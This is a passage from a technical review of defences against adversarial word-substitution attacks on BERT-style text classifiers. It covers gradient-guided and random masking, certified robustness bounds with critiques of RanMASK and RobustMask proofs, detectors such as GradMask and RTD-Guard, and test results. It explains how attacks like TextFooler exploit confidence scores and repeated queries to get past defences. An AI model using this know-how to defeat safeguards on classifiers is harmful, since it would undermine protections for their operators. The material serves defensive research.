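Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TextShield*, derive a more direct link between saliency and attacks. Their system detects adversarial texts from saliency scores and then replaces the suspicious words with common synonyms. In the derivation, the attacker wants a particular wrong label and moves each embedding e_i so as to reduce the loss L for that label:

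new e_i = e_i − r × ∂L/∂e_i

The number r sets the size of the step. If F is the probability of the currently predicted label, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂e_i = (∂L/∂F) × (∂F/∂e_i)

The first factor is the same for every word, so the length of a word's step is proportional to the size of the second factor, which is the word's saliency. The most salient words therefore move the furthest.

The conclusion holds for an attacker who can move embeddings freely, and Shen and colleagues say they treat embeddings as continuous for clarity. A real attacker has to replace one word with another. Suppose one word has a saliency of 2 and its nearest alternative is 4 units away, while another has a saliency of 1 and its nearest alternative is 1 unit away. If both embeddings move straight towards their alternatives as r grows, the less salient word changes first, because it passes the halfway point at r =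 0.5 and the other word does so at r = 1.

TextFooler, PWWS and BAE do not take gradient steps, and their word rankings need not match the order of saliency. The derivation also concerns the original words, whereas the defender sees their replacements. TextShield does not depend on the derivation being exact, because Shen and colleagues train its detector on clean and adversarial texts.

### A guarantee from random masks

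A defender who masks words at random can guarantee that a prediction will stay the same when an attacker alters up to a fixed number of words, whatever the replacements are. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, proved this for images in which an attacker changes a few pixels. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, adapted it to text as RanMASK.

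RanMASK makes many copies of a text of n words. In each copy, it keeps k words at random positions and masks the rest. A classifier trained on such copies labels each one, and RanMASK returns the most common label. If an attacker has altered d words and a copy keeps none of them, that copy is identical to the copy the same mask would have produced from the original text. The classifier therefore gives both the same label.

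There are C(n, k) ways to choose which k words to keep, and C(n−d, k) of them avoid every altered word. The chance that no altered word survives is therefore

q = C(n−d, k) / C(n, k)

For a text of 20 words with 4 kept, there are C(20, 4) = 4,845 ways to choose the kept words. With one altered word, C(19, 4) = 3,876 of these choices avoid it, so q = 0.80. Considering the altered words one at a time gives the same result. The mask covers the first with probability 16/20, the second with probability 15/19 if it has covered the first, and the third with probability 14/18 if it has covered the first two.

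At worst, every copy that keeps an altered word switches from the correct label to a wrong one. The correct label's share of the vote, p, then falls by at most 1 − q, the share of such copies, which Levine and Feizi call Δ. The altered words cannot change the winning label if p − Δ > 0.5.

| Altered words | q with 4 of 20 words kept | Vote share must exceed | q with 2 of 20 words kept | Vote share must exceed |
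|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.49 | impossible | 0.72 | 0.78 |

With three altered words and four kept, the required share would be 1.01, so even a unanimous vote would not be enough. Keeping fewer words makes the certificate easier to obtain but gives the classifier less text to work with. The defender also has to estimate p from a sample of copies. Zeng and colleagues used 5,000 copies per text, and their guarantee for each text holds with 95% confidence.

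If the defender masks each word independently with probability b, the mask covers all d altered words with probability b^d, and the vote share can fall by at most 1 − b^d. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, derive a general bound for randomised defences of this kind and show that no tighter bound is possible if the defender knows only the vote share.

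Zeng and colleagues tried to improve on the simple certificate. Some copies that keep an altered word would have been labelled wrongly even without the alteration, so the attacker cannot take a correct vote from them. If β is the share of copies keeping an altered word that were labelled correctly in the original text, the correct label's vote share falls by at most βΔ rather than Δ. The bound p − βΔ is valid, but β depends on which words the attacker chooses. They replace β with the overall vote share p because they found the two almost equal when the altered positions are random, but an attacker does not choose positions at random.

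An invented example with two labels shows how the approximation can fail. Suppose again that each copy keeps 4 of 20 words. Every copy containing one particular word gets the correct label, and the other copies get it 60% of the time, so the correct label's vote share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68. Zeng and colleagues' approximation gives 0.68 − 0.68 × 0.2 = 0.54 and certifies the text against one altered word. But if an attacker replaces that word with one that makes every copy containing it wrong, the correct label's share falls to 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so it loses the vote. The simple certificate gives 0.68 − 0.2 = 0.48 and correctly does not certify the text.

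Zeng and colleagues report certifying more than half of the test texts against any five altered words on AG News, and against any two on SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences. Both word counts are probably one too high. With the true β, p − βΔ is the share of all copies that are both correct and free of altered words, so it can't exceed q. Certifying one altered word therefore requires masking more than half of the text, yet they report that RanMASK certifies one word on SST-2 when it masks only 20%. The error seems to come from the printed algorithm, which raises the number of altered words until the condition fails and then returns that number, the first it could not certify.

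A later comparison is consistent with this explanation. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, ran RanMASK on AG News with 80% of the words masked and certified a median of two altered words, whereas Zeng and colleagues report three. Other differences between the experiments may also have contributed to the gap.

Heavy masking reduces accuracy, especially when a few words determine the label. On AG News, RanMASK classified 96.2% of clean texts correctly with 40% of the words masked and 91.1% with 90% masked. On SST-2, accuracy fell from 92.4% with 30% masked to 81.4% with 80% masked, and with 90% masked the classifier could not learn the task. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a text whose only positive word is "love". If the mask covers "love" in more than half of the copies, the majority vote is likely to give the wrong label. A certificate against one altered word requires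 that much masking, so such a text cannot be certified.

RanMASK's guarantee covers only word replacements. Huang and colleagues point out that it no longer holds if an attacker inserts a single word. Their method deletes words at random instead of masking them, so a copy in which the inserted word has been deleted contains no trace of the insertion. It certifies any mixture of insertions, deletions and replacements up to a total number of edits. The median certified total was two edits on AG News and eight on a set of much longer news articles.

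### Random masks for search rankings

*RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies random masking to search engines, where an attacker edits a document to raise its ranking. The ranking model scores many masked copies of each document from 0 to 1 for relevance, and RobustMask averages the scores. A certificate should guarantee that changing a limited number of words cannot bring a lower-ranked document into the top K. That requires the document in position K to outscore the next document by more than an attacker could add.

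By the same counting argument, altering R words can raise a document's average score by at most βΔ, where β here is the average score of the copies that keep an altered word. Liu and colleagues multiply this bound by 1/C(T, k), the probability of each mask when k of T words are kept. But Δ is already the sum of the probabilities of all masks that leave an altered word visible, so they include the mask probability twice. For 20 words with 4 kept, this makes the bound 4,845 times too small.

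The same factor appears in Liu and colleagues' certification algorithm, so their main theoretical result is not a sound guarantee. That result states that more than 20% of candidates in the top ten are certified against changes to up to 30% of their content. A correct bound would be far less favourable at that level, because if an attacker alters 30 words of a 100-word document and the defender masks 90% of the words, 98% of the copies still contain at least one altered word. The measured results do not depend on the theorem. They report that RobustMask cut the success rate of PRADA, an attack on ranking models, from 57.4% to 16.7%.

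### When the mask depends on the text

The counting argument works because the defender chooses the mask at random, without looking at the words. Any set of positions is then as likely to be masked in the altered text as in the original, so the masked copies can be compared in pairs. With gradient-guided masking, the attacker's words affect the saliency scores and therefore which words are masked. Even if the mask covers every altered word, the masked text may differ from the masked original because the rule has also masked different unaltered words.

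Choosing masks by gradient also means that the chance of hiding an altered word is no longer fixed. When RanMASK keeps 4 words out of 20, any given word stays unmasked in 20% of the copies on average, whatever its meaning. If a gradient rule masks the four most salient words, an altered word that ranks fifth is never masked. RSMI's second vote draws masks at random, but only from the N most salient tokens, so an altered token outside that group stays unmasked in all 50 copies.

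One could try to repair the proof by adding a term for the change in the masks. Let t be the largest difference between the probabilities that the original and altered texts give to any collection of masks. The vote share can then fall by at most Δ + t, with Δ computed for the altered text's masks. For a fixed rule, t is 0 if the alteration leaves the choice of mask unchanged and 1 otherwise. When t is 1, the bound allows the whole vote share to be lost, so it guarantees nothing. For a random draw weighted by saliency, as in LMAg, t can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The defender would need an upper limit on t that holds for every alteration the attacker might make, including those that change the gradients sharply.

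The same problem arises with Gaussian noise. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) points out that the usual proof applies only if the original and altered inputs share the same noise distribution. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, found that earlier methods that adjusted the noise to each input lacked valid guarantees. The researchers could restore a guarantee only by tightly restricting how fast the amount of noise changes from one input to the next.

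Zeng and colleagues tested a version of RanMASK that is more likely to mask words to which a language model assigns low probability. On SST-2, it raised robust accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 12.9% to 23.4%. They used this version only to measure accuracy under attack, and computed the certificates with uniformly random masks.

A defender can certify a mask that depends on the input if they limit how much the choice of mask can reveal about the attacker's changes. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) does this for images. It computes the mask from a noisy version of the image, then uses differential privacy, a theory that bounds how much a small change to an input can affect a random output, to cover both choosing the mask and classifying the masked image. On ImageNet, a large image collection, this raised certified accuracy by up to 1.6 percentage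 points over smoothing without an adaptive mask.

Text allows a simpler way to combine a gradient-guided mask with a guarantee. *MaskPure* (2024) masks words at random, fills the gaps with a language model and then classifies the result. RanMASK's argument also applies here because the language model receives only the masked copy, so identical masked copies lead to the same distribution of labels. A gradient rule could replace the language model. If the defender first masks words at random, then computes gradients and chooses further masks using only the remaining words, the simple certificate still applies. The gradient rule might raise or lower the vote share, but the random mask alone would limit how much an attacker can change that share.

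## Tests on ready-made adversarial texts

No proof covers gradient-guided masking, so the evidence for it is experimental. The simplest experiments are fixed-example tests, which use texts made in advance to attack the undefended classifier. Most of these tests measure detection, and a few also check whether the most salient tokens are the ones the attacker changed.

### Whether gradients find the altered words

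Moon and colleagues measured what share of the altered tokens were among the five most salient in each text. For RoBERTa, the share was 72% on IMDb, a set of long film reviews, and 49% on AG News. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, it was 48% and 32%. Five tokens chosen at random would include about 2.5% of the altered tokens in the film reviews, which they cut to 200 tokens, and about 10% in a typical news item.

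The shares are also limited because five masks can cover at most five altered tokens. Jin and colleagues found that TextFooler changed about nine words in a typical AG News item, and five out of nine is 56%. Moon and colleagues do not name the attack behind their figures, but if it changed as many words as TextFooler, 49% is close to the best possible result. Several altered words would still be in the text, which is a bigger problem for a defence that has to return the right label than for a detector, which may need to disturb only some of the attacker's words.

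Tuck and Verma compared four ways of ranking words for their detector, GPS: gradient saliency, two scores based on attention weights, and random order. They tested RoBERTa and DeBERTa, a newer related model, against three attacks. TextFooler and BERT-Attack replace whole words, while DeepWordBug misspells them. Gradient saliency was best at placing replaced words near the top of the ranking. When an attack had changed between one and six words of a Yelp review, the 20 most salient words included more than 80% of the changed words.

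Twenty words is a lot to allow, though. A random choice of 20 would include 13% of the altered words in a 150-word review, and almost half of them in a 43-word news item, the average length in AG News.

Tuck and Verma also tried integrated gradients on AG News texts that TextFooler had altered to fool RoBERTa. They scored each word ranking from 0 to 1, giving more credit when altered words were nearer the top. Plain gradients scored above 0.7, while integrated gradients stayed below 0.65 even with 100 steps. The gradient norm also did better on BERT in the planted-token test.

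### Masking random words

GPS masks the 20 top-ranked words one at a time and measures how far each mask moves the average of the model's final vectors. Masking moved this average 1.93 times as far for adversarial texts as for clean ones when the words were chosen by gradient, and 1.88 times as far when they were chosen at random. Tuck and Verma conclude that adversarial texts are generally unstable, regardless of how the words are ranked. Masking almost any word, including those the attacker left alone, has a larger effect in an altered text than in a clean one.

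Detection accuracy still depended on how GPS ranked the words. Averaged over the 18 combinations of dataset, model and attack, GPS correctly classified 88.5% of texts as clean or adversarial when it masked words ranked by gradient, and 77.5% when it masked random words.

Better choice of words may not explain the whole gap. For each masked word, GPS gives a small trained network the distance the text moved and the word's importance score. The random version sets the importance of every chosen word to 1, so the network also loses the saliency values, which are informative on their own. TextShield, a detector by Shen and colleagues, feeds saliency scores to a trained network without masking anything. Tuck and Verma rebuilt it from its description, and their version averaged 84.2% in the same 18 tests. A cleaner control would mask random words but still give the network the gradient scores.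 Tuck and Verma do not report one.

Better localisation correlated with better detection on some datasets. The rank correlation was 0.90 on AG News and 0.72 on Yelp, but only 0.26 on IMDb, which is not statistically significant. For DeepWordBug, it was −0.10. On IMDb reviews with misspellings, choosing words at random already gave an accuracy of about 93%, so finding the misspelled words could add little.

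GPS also needs training on examples of attacks, and that training does not always transfer to other attacks. When Tuck and Verma trained it on DeepWordBug's misspellings, its F1 score was 94% on that attack and 65% on BERT-Attack. Training on TextFooler transferred better, with an F1 score of 84% on BERT-Attack.

### How well GradMask detects attacks

Unlike GPS, GradMask needs no training on attacks. Moon and colleagues tested it against TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and A2T, which uses gradients to choose which words to change. The table gives the range of results for RoBERTa across the four attacks. In MNLI, the classifier judges whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

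| Dataset | Average length in words | AUROC | False positives at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 215 | 95–96% | 7–10% |
| AG News | 43 | 83–97% | 6–40% |
| SST-2 | 20 | 78–85% | 35–62% |
| MNLI | 30 | 70–78% | 55–74% |

GradMask works best on long texts, which leave more context after masking. On MNLI, catching 95% of attacks means rejecting more than half of the clean inputs, too many for most applications.

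AUROC on AG News varied widely by attack, from about 96% against TextFooler and PWWS to about 84% against BAE and A2T. Moon and colleagues suggest that strong attacks choose and craft their words more carefully, so masking those words disrupts the attack more. The low score against A2T is surprising for gradient-guided masking, because A2T also uses gradients to choose which words to replace. However, it uses the gradients of the original words, and the replacements may have smaller gradients.

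The choice of clean texts may also explain the low scores. Moon and colleagues paired each adversarial text with its own original. BAE and A2T fooled RoBERTa on only 16% and 13% of the AG News texts, so the clean half of those tests consists of the few texts whose labels were easiest to change. Masking may change the classifier's confidence in such texts a lot even when they are unaltered.

A later experiment supports this explanation. In *RTD-Guard*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran GradMask on a public benchmark of adversarial texts made against BERT. In the benchmark's standard set-up, as Yin and colleagues describe it, the clean texts are a random sample from the test set, separate from the texts that were attacked. Against BAE on AG News, GradMask had an AUROC of 94.5% on this benchmark and 75.3% in Moon and colleagues' test with BERT. Against TextFooler, which succeeds on most texts,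 the figures were 96.4% and 95.6%. The classifiers and attack settings may also have differed, but the gap is large only for BAE, which rarely succeeds.

Ordinary traffic is more like a random sample, so GradMask may perform better on average than its lowest scores suggest. The false alarms would then be mainly on texts that the classifier already labels with low confidence.

### Low confidence as a rival signal

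Adversarial texts often lie close to the classifier's decision boundary, so a defender could reject every text that the classifier labels with low confidence, without computing gradients or masking words. Moon and colleagues compared this rule with GradMask on RoBERTa under the PWWS attack.

| Dataset | AUROC, low confidence | AUROC, GradMask | False positives at 95% detection, low confidence | False positives at 95% detection, GradMask |
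|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 92.2% | 95.4% | 34.4% | 8.6% |
| AG News | 94.4% | 95.7% | 24.6% | 9.3% |
| SST-2 | 87.9% | 85.5% | 58.9% | 38.5% |

Flagging low-confidence predictions came close to GradMask's AUROC on IMDb and AG News and beat it on SST-2. GradMask's advantage is much clearer when a defender wants to catch nearly every attack, because it then raises far fewer false alarms. GradMask also did better against an attack that misspells words. Against that attack on AG News, its AUROC with RoBERTa was 85.6%, compared with 65.8% for flagging low confidence, but the gap narrowed to five points with DistilBERT.

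GradMask's score partly measures low confidence. Suppose that masking lowers the logit of a two-label classifier by 1. Confidence of 50% then falls to 27%, a squared change of 0.053, while confidence of 95% falls to 87%, a squared change of 0.006. The same change in the logit therefore produces a score about nine times as high at the decision boundary, where confidence is 50%. A mask that affected the logits of clean and adversarial texts equally would still give the adversarial ones higher scores if they were closer to the boundary.

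Far-boundary texts, which the attacker has pushed well past the boundary, would help separate the two signals. Yin and colleagues found that rejecting texts for low confidence worked much worse on them. They did not test GradMask, but their own detector, ADDMU, uses random masking. It makes 100 copies of a text, masks 10% to 40% of the tokens at random, and averages the drop in the original label's probability. It combines this average with a measure of how much the prediction varies when parts of the network are switched off at random.

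ADDMU kept more than 90% of its performance on far-boundary texts. Masking can therefore probably reveal instability that doesn't show in the classifier's confidence, though some of the performance may come from the second measure. ADDMU doesn't use gradients, so the result supports masking in general more than the choice of salient words.

### When the most influential word is the wrong one to mask

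A gradient only estimates the effect of masking a word, but a defender can measure it exactly by masking every word in turn and keeping the largest change in confidence. Moon and colleagues tried this exhaustive search on 100 pairs of texts from each of two datasets. It did much worse than GradMask with one mask, although they had expected it to find the best position to mask. Its AUROC was 62% on IMDb and 74% on AG News, compared with 96% and 94% for GradMask.

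The search failed because it also found influential words in clean texts. On clean AG News items, the mean squared change in confidence was 41 out of 100 when the word it chose was masked, compared with 2.8 for the word GradMask chose. The gradient therefore usually did not identify the word whose masking would have changed the confidence most, which kept false alarms down.

This complicates the usual explanation of why GradMask works. If gradients reliably found the most influential word in every text, GradMask would behave like the exhaustive search. Its success depends on gradients being a better guide to influence in adversarial texts than in clean ones. This could happen if adversarial texts lie closer to the decision boundary, because when the classifier is very confident, a small change to a word's embedding may show little about the effect of removing the word.

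Changing the classifier can upset this balance. Moon and colleagues retrained DistilBERT on texts altered by TextFooler, a common way to make a classifier more robust, and then attacked it again. GradMask's AUROC rose from 54% to 74% on one set of single-sentence film reviews and stayed at 95% on AG News, but fell from 81% to 34% on SST-2. A value below 50% means that masking usually changed the confidence more for clean texts than for adversarial ones. Retraining also lowered the SST-2 classifier's accuracy on clean texts from 92% to 83%. A defender who combines GradMask with robust training therefore has to test the combination.

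### Masking one word at a time and refilling the gaps

GradMLMD, the detector by Zhang and colleagues, counts how often refilling a salient word changes the label. This avoids the problem that made the exhaustive search fail, because one influential word can greatly increase the largest change in confidence but adds only a few label changes to the count.

Zhang and colleagues separated the effects of the two design choices by removing the refilling from GradMLMD and adding it to GradMask. The table shows their F1 scores averaged over IMDb and AG News and four attacks: TextFooler, PWWS, DeepWordBug and TextBugger, which also alters characters.

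| Detector | BERT | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| GradMask | 92.4% | 78.0% |
| GradMask with refilling | 94.0% | 83.0% |
| GradMLMD without refilling | 91.9% | 89.8% |
| GradMLMD | 95.2% | 93.7% |

Refilling helped in every comparison, but the evidence for masking one word at a time is weaker. Zhang and colleagues report that GradMLMD without refilling beat GradMask by an average of 5.6 points, which they attribute to the noise from masking several words at once. The whole advantage comes from the convolutional network, an older type of classifier. On BERT, GradMask was half a point ahead.

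GradMask's scoring rule may have worsened the results for the convolutional network more than its simultaneous masks did. Zhang and colleagues note that such networks make predictions with moderate confidence, so masking changes that confidence only slightly. Counting label changes does not depend on the classifier's confidence.

GradMLMD's extra accuracy on BERT takes much more computation. For a 43-word news item, GradMLMD masks 13 words and runs the classifier on 39 refilled texts, while GradMask needs one backward pass and one masked text.

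Without gradients, the detector would need even more computation. Masking every word gave almost the same F1 scores as masking the salient 30%; the largest reported loss was 1.1 points. In another experiment on AG News, F1 rose steeply until the detector masked about half of the words. Zhang and colleagues averaged that experiment over five runs, which suggests that they chose the words at random. If so, gradients let the detector perform as well by masking 30% of the words as it would by masking many more at random.

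### Altered words and meaningful words

Gradients identify the words that matter to the classifier, which in clean text include the words that carry the meaning. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by looking for words that seem out of place. Their detector, RTD-Guard, uses ELECTRA, a language model trained to spot tokens that another network had replaced with plausible alternatives. An attacker who replaces words with synonyms makes the same kind of change.

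RTD-Guard masks the five tokens that ELECTRA scores as most likely to be replacements, then computes the squared change in confidence, as GradMask does. Comparing the two therefore nearly isolates the effect of how the masked words are chosen, although GradMask masked only one or two tokens in these tests.

In one example, an attacker changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter" in a news item about an e-mail scam. BERT then labelled the item World with 54% confidence. After RTD-Guard masked most of the altered phrase and an unaltered "chief" in the headline, BERT again labelled the item Science and Technology, with 96% confidence.

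RTD-Guard had a higher AUROC than GradMask on all 12 combinations of dataset and attack in the benchmark, which covered three datasets and four attacks. The margins ranged from 0.6 to 3.8 points, with an average of two. They look larger when measured by the share of attacks missed. With the threshold set to reject 10% of clean texts, GradMask missed 9.4% of BAE's attacks on AG News, while RTD-Guard missed 1.9%. Even a version of RTD-Guard with a much smaller ELECTRA model (14 million parameters) had a higher AUROC than GradMask against all four attacks on AG News.

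The gap between the two detectors widened when Zhu and colleagues masked more tokens. GradMask's F1 score fell, mainly because it rejected more clean texts, while RTD-Guard's stayed level or improved. Zhu and colleagues call the cause "signal entanglement". The gradient picks out the attacker's words in an adversarial text, but in a clean review it picks out adjectives such as "superb", and masking several of them removes the evidence for the label. RTD-Guard masks the words that look least natural, which in clean text are typically names, rare terms and connecting words that a classifier can usually do without.

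In Moon and colleagues' own tests, using a few masks instead of one could help GradMask on longer texts. Going from one mask to three reduced RoBERTa's false-positive rate at 95% detection from 14.3% to 8.6% on IMDb and from 13.9% to 9.3% on AG News, but raised it slightly on SST-2, from 38.5% to 40.9%. A fixed number of masks therefore suits some datasets better than others, and the method is limited against an attacker who changes many words in a short text.

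Entanglement could also explain why refilling improved GradMask. If GradMask hides a meaningful word in a clean text, the language model may restore a similar one and so prevent a false alarm. RTD-Guard rarely hides such words, so it should gain little from refilling. As alternatives to masking, Zhu and colleagues tried refilling the gaps, deleting the suspicious tokens, and replacing them with an "unknown" token. On AG News, none of these changed the AUROC by more than 1.3 points, and masking gave the best result against every attack.

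They also attribute GradMask's weakness to the defender computing gradients at the attacker's label instead of the true one. That cannot affect the ranking when there are only two labels. RTD-Guard led by an average of 3.0 points on AG News, which has four labels, compared with 2.1 on IMDb and 0.9 on Yelp, which have two. The wrong label may therefore contribute to GradMask's deficit on AG News, but the deficits on IMDb and Yelp must have another cause.

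ELECTRA's signal depends on the attacker's words looking unnatural. The detector's success against BAE is therefore encouraging, because BAE uses a language model to choose words that fit the context. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the detector also needs an ELECTRA-style model for the language of the text.

### Texts aimed at a different system

In all of these tests, the attacker searched for words that would fool the undefended classifier, and usually stopped at the first wrong label. Low confidence, instability under random masking and unusual gradients may be side effects of that stopping rule. Zhang and colleagues say TextFooler is easy to detect because its texts stay close to the decision boundary. Shen and colleagues also found TextFooler easier to detect than two weaker attacks based on genetic algorithms, so a high detection rate does not imply that a defence can handle stronger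 attacks.

Fixed texts can also make a defence look better at recovering labels than it is. With BERT on IMDb, TextShield, which replaces suspicious words with synonyms, correctly labelled 90.5% of the texts from one genetic attack but only 88.3% of clean texts. Since the defended system was more accurate on the attack texts than on clean ones, they no longer worked as an attack on it. Recovery is especially easy with two labels, because a detector that recognises an adversarial text could reverse the classifier's answer.

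Choosing words by saliency helped TextShield. When Shen and colleagues replaced rare words instead, accuracy on adversarial texts fell by 7 to 11 points, and when they replaced nouns and verbs, it fell by 6 to 7. Saliency was therefore the best of the rules they tried for repairing ready-made adversarial texts, but these comparisons don't show whether an attacker could have found other replacements that the rule would miss.

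An attacker with access to the whole system would see which texts it rejects and could keep searching for one it accepts. Zhang and colleagues did not run such an attack, but they expect it to be difficult against GradMLMD because the attacker would need words that fool the classifier and that the language model still treats as ordinary.

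## Tests in which the attacker queries the defended classifier

In a harder test, the attacker runs the attack on the defended classifier itself. This section covers standard attacks, such as TextFooler and PWWS, which use the classifier's outputs but not the rule for choosing which words to mask.

### One defence under both tests

Xu and colleagues tested LMAg in both ways. LMAg masks words at random, with more salient words more likely to be masked, and then fills the gaps. The tests used BERT classifiers, five datasets of news items and reviews, and five attacks: TextFooler, PWWS, BAE, BERT-Attack and SememePSO. BERT-Attack, like BAE, takes its replacements from a language model, while SememePSO swaps words that share the same basic units of meaning.

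The tests compared LMAg with two other defences. Adversarial training trained the classifier further on texts that TextFooler had altered to fool it. Synonym encoding replaced every word with the most frequent word in its synonym group, so that swapping one synonym for another should make no difference. The table gives the average change in accuracy under attack, in percentage points.

| Defence | Ready-made texts | Attack run on the defended classifier |
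|---|---|---|
| LMAg | +51.5 | +17.3 |
| Adversarial training | +53.7 | +6.6 |
| Synonym encoding | more than +45 | below zero |

The undefended classifiers averaged about 21% accuracy under attack and 92% on unaltered texts. LMAg therefore reached roughly 72% in the first test but only 38% in the second.

The defence helps less in these tests because most attacks stop at their first success. A text prepared against the undefended classifier therefore often only just fools it, while a search against the defended classifier continues after each failure. Suppose each altered text has a 20% chance of fooling the defence. An attacker using a prepared text gets one try, so the defence works 80% of the time. An attacker who can try ten variants, each with an independent 20% chance, succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Real variants resemble one another, so their chances are not independent,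 but extra tries still help the attacker.

Adversarial training lost more of its gain than LMAg did. Its extra training texts came from TextFooler's attack on the original classifier, as did some of the ready-made test texts. The classifier had therefore been trained on almost exactly what the first test measured. Xu and colleagues point out that once a classifier has improved, it needs new adversarial texts to improve further.

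Randomness may account for some of LMAg's remaining 17.3 points. LMAg draws new masks each time it processes a text and takes a vote over ten rewrites. TextFooler and PWWS need a confidence score, and Xu and colleagues do not specify which score they gave the attacks. If the score was the share of the ten votes, it could change only in steps of a tenth, and it would sometimes change when the text had not. The attacks would then often misjudge which words mattered.

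### RSMI against three attacks

Moon and colleagues reported much larger gains for RSMI, their classifier with noisy layers and gradient-guided masks. They ran TextFooler, PWWS and BAE on 1,000 texts each from IMDb, AG News and QNLI, a dataset in which the classifier judges whether a sentence answers a question. They used the attacks' default settings, without the extra limits that some other evaluations place on the attacker.

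The comparison included four other defences. FreeLB perturbs the embeddings during training, and InfoBERT adds a training penalty meant to filter out noisy information. SAFER combines predictions on copies of the text in which words are randomly swapped for synonyms. Data augmentation, the simplest of the four, adds adversarial texts to the training set. The table shows the results for RoBERTa, with robust accuracy averaged over the three attacks.

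| Dataset | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, RSMI | Robust accuracy, undefended | Robust accuracy, best other defence | Robust accuracy, RSMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 93.1% | 93.0% | 8.1% | 38.8% (SAFER) | 77.5% |
| AG News | 93.9% | 94.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% (augmentation) | 81.5% |
| QNLI | 91.9% | 91.8% | 35.0% | 43.0% (SAFER) | 56.6% |

RSMI cut the attack success rate on IMDb from 91% to 17%. Moon and colleagues describe it as two to three times better than existing methods, which holds on IMDb but not on AG News or QNLI. It was about 15% better than data augmentation on AG News and about 30% better than SAFER on QNLI.

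The gain on AG News is smaller partly because BAE is weak there. The undefended RoBERTa still classified 80.0% of the news items correctly under BAE, which left little room for improvement, and RSMI reached 88.6%. Under TextFooler, RSMI raised accuracy by 50 points, from 23.9% to 74.1%. The QNLI result is harder to explain this way, since RSMI reached only 49.0% under TextFooler. A question and a single sentence provide little extra context, and masking a word may remove the part of the sentence that answers the question.

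The gains with BERT were smaller on IMDb, where average robust accuracy rose from 11.3% to 65.1%, and similar on AG News, where it rose from 43.9% to 75.1%. Moon and colleagues also tested larger models against TextFooler. RoBERTa-Large improved from 21.2% to 87.4% on IMDb. T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter model that produces its answers as text, improved less, from 27.6% to 62.9%.

These differences are too big to be sampling error. With 1,000 texts, an accuracy of 77% has a margin of error of about 2.6 points at 95% confidence. Variation between training runs matters more. Moon and colleagues trained each defence three times on IMDb and put the best run in the main comparison, which raised FreeLB's score more than RSMI's. Under TextFooler, RSMI's best RoBERTa run scored 73.4%, against an average of 71.0%. FreeLB's best run scored 17.3%, against an average of 9.2%, and its worst scored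 0.2%.

Clean accuracy looks slightly worse for RSMI on the whole IMDb test set than on the sample of 1,000. Averaged over the three runs, RSMI with RoBERTa classified 92.1% of the clean reviews correctly, compared with 93.8% for FreeLB and 94.1% for InfoBERT.

RSMI's 3.5-fold increase in prediction time comes mainly from the gradients it computes before masking. With the mask switched off at prediction time, it ran at normal speed. Training took 1.9 times as long as usual with RSMI, 2.8 times with FreeLB and 5.4 times with InfoBERT, but FreeLB and InfoBERT add no time at prediction.

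A later paper, *DiffuseDef* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), gives a lower figure for RSMI's computation, 92 billion arithmetic operations for a 256-token text, which is twice the 46 billion of a plain BERT. That covers only about two passes through the network, but RSMI's second vote alone needs 50 passes, or about 2,300 billion operations. The actual amount of computation therefore depends on how many texts reach the second vote.

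### Robustness from hidden scores

In the tests above, Moon and colleagues had RSMI return a score averaged over its 50 copies instead of its usual majority vote, because a vote would hide the scores that TextFooler and PWWS need.

Suppose that deleting "perfect" from a review lowers the average probability of "positive" from 0.95 to 0.75, while all 50 copies still get the label "positive". If TextFooler receives the averaged probabilities, it gives "perfect" an importance of about 0.20 and attacks it early. If it receives only the winning label, the importance is zero because the label hasn't changed. Most other words also score zero, so the order of attack becomes arbitrary. The attack also can't identify which synonym lowers the probability most, so it can't combine small drops from several words to change the label. Jin and colleagues had already found that TextFooler is much weaker without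 its ranking.

Moon and colleagues measured the effect by attacking the majority-vote version as well. The table shows robust accuracy under TextFooler.

| Classifier and dataset | Averaged scores | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDb | 56.4% | 77.2% |
| BERT, AG News | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| BERT, QNLI | 41.2% | 63.6% |
| RoBERTa, IMDb | 73.4% | 81.9% |
| RoBERTa, AG News | 74.1% | 86.1% |
| RoBERTa, QNLI | 49.0% | 68.0% |

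Voting added between 8.5 and 22.4 points without changing the network's training or masks. For BERT on AG News, the gain from voting was larger than the whole difference between RSMI and data augmentation, which scored 54.9% in the same test.

Moon and colleagues suggest that majority voting could still be a practical defence against attacks that need scores. That is reasonable for a service that publishes only labels, but some attacks need only a label. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe one, SSPAttack, in the review of earlier work in *Defensive Dual Masking for Robust Adversarial Defense*. It starts with a text in which synonyms have already replaced many words, undoes the replacements it does not need, and moves the rest closer to the original meaning. It does not have to rank words by small changes in confidence, so a majority vote would withhold much less of the information it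 uses. None of the three attacks that Moon and colleagues ran works this way.

A classifier can hide useful scores from an attacker even without voting. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) discusses work on classifiers that are nearly certain of every answer. Deleting a word barely changes such a classifier's confidence, so the attacker can't use the scores to guide the search, and the classifier looks more robust than it is. Wang and Lin repeat that work's term for this effect, an "illusion of robustness".

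Averaging the scores does not make RSMI's output fully predictable, because its noise and some of its masks change with every query. Moon and colleagues resubmitted altered texts that had fooled RSMI, 1,000 times each. In any given round, RSMI classified most of them correctly, so many of the attacker's successes had depended on the particular noise and masks drawn for that query.

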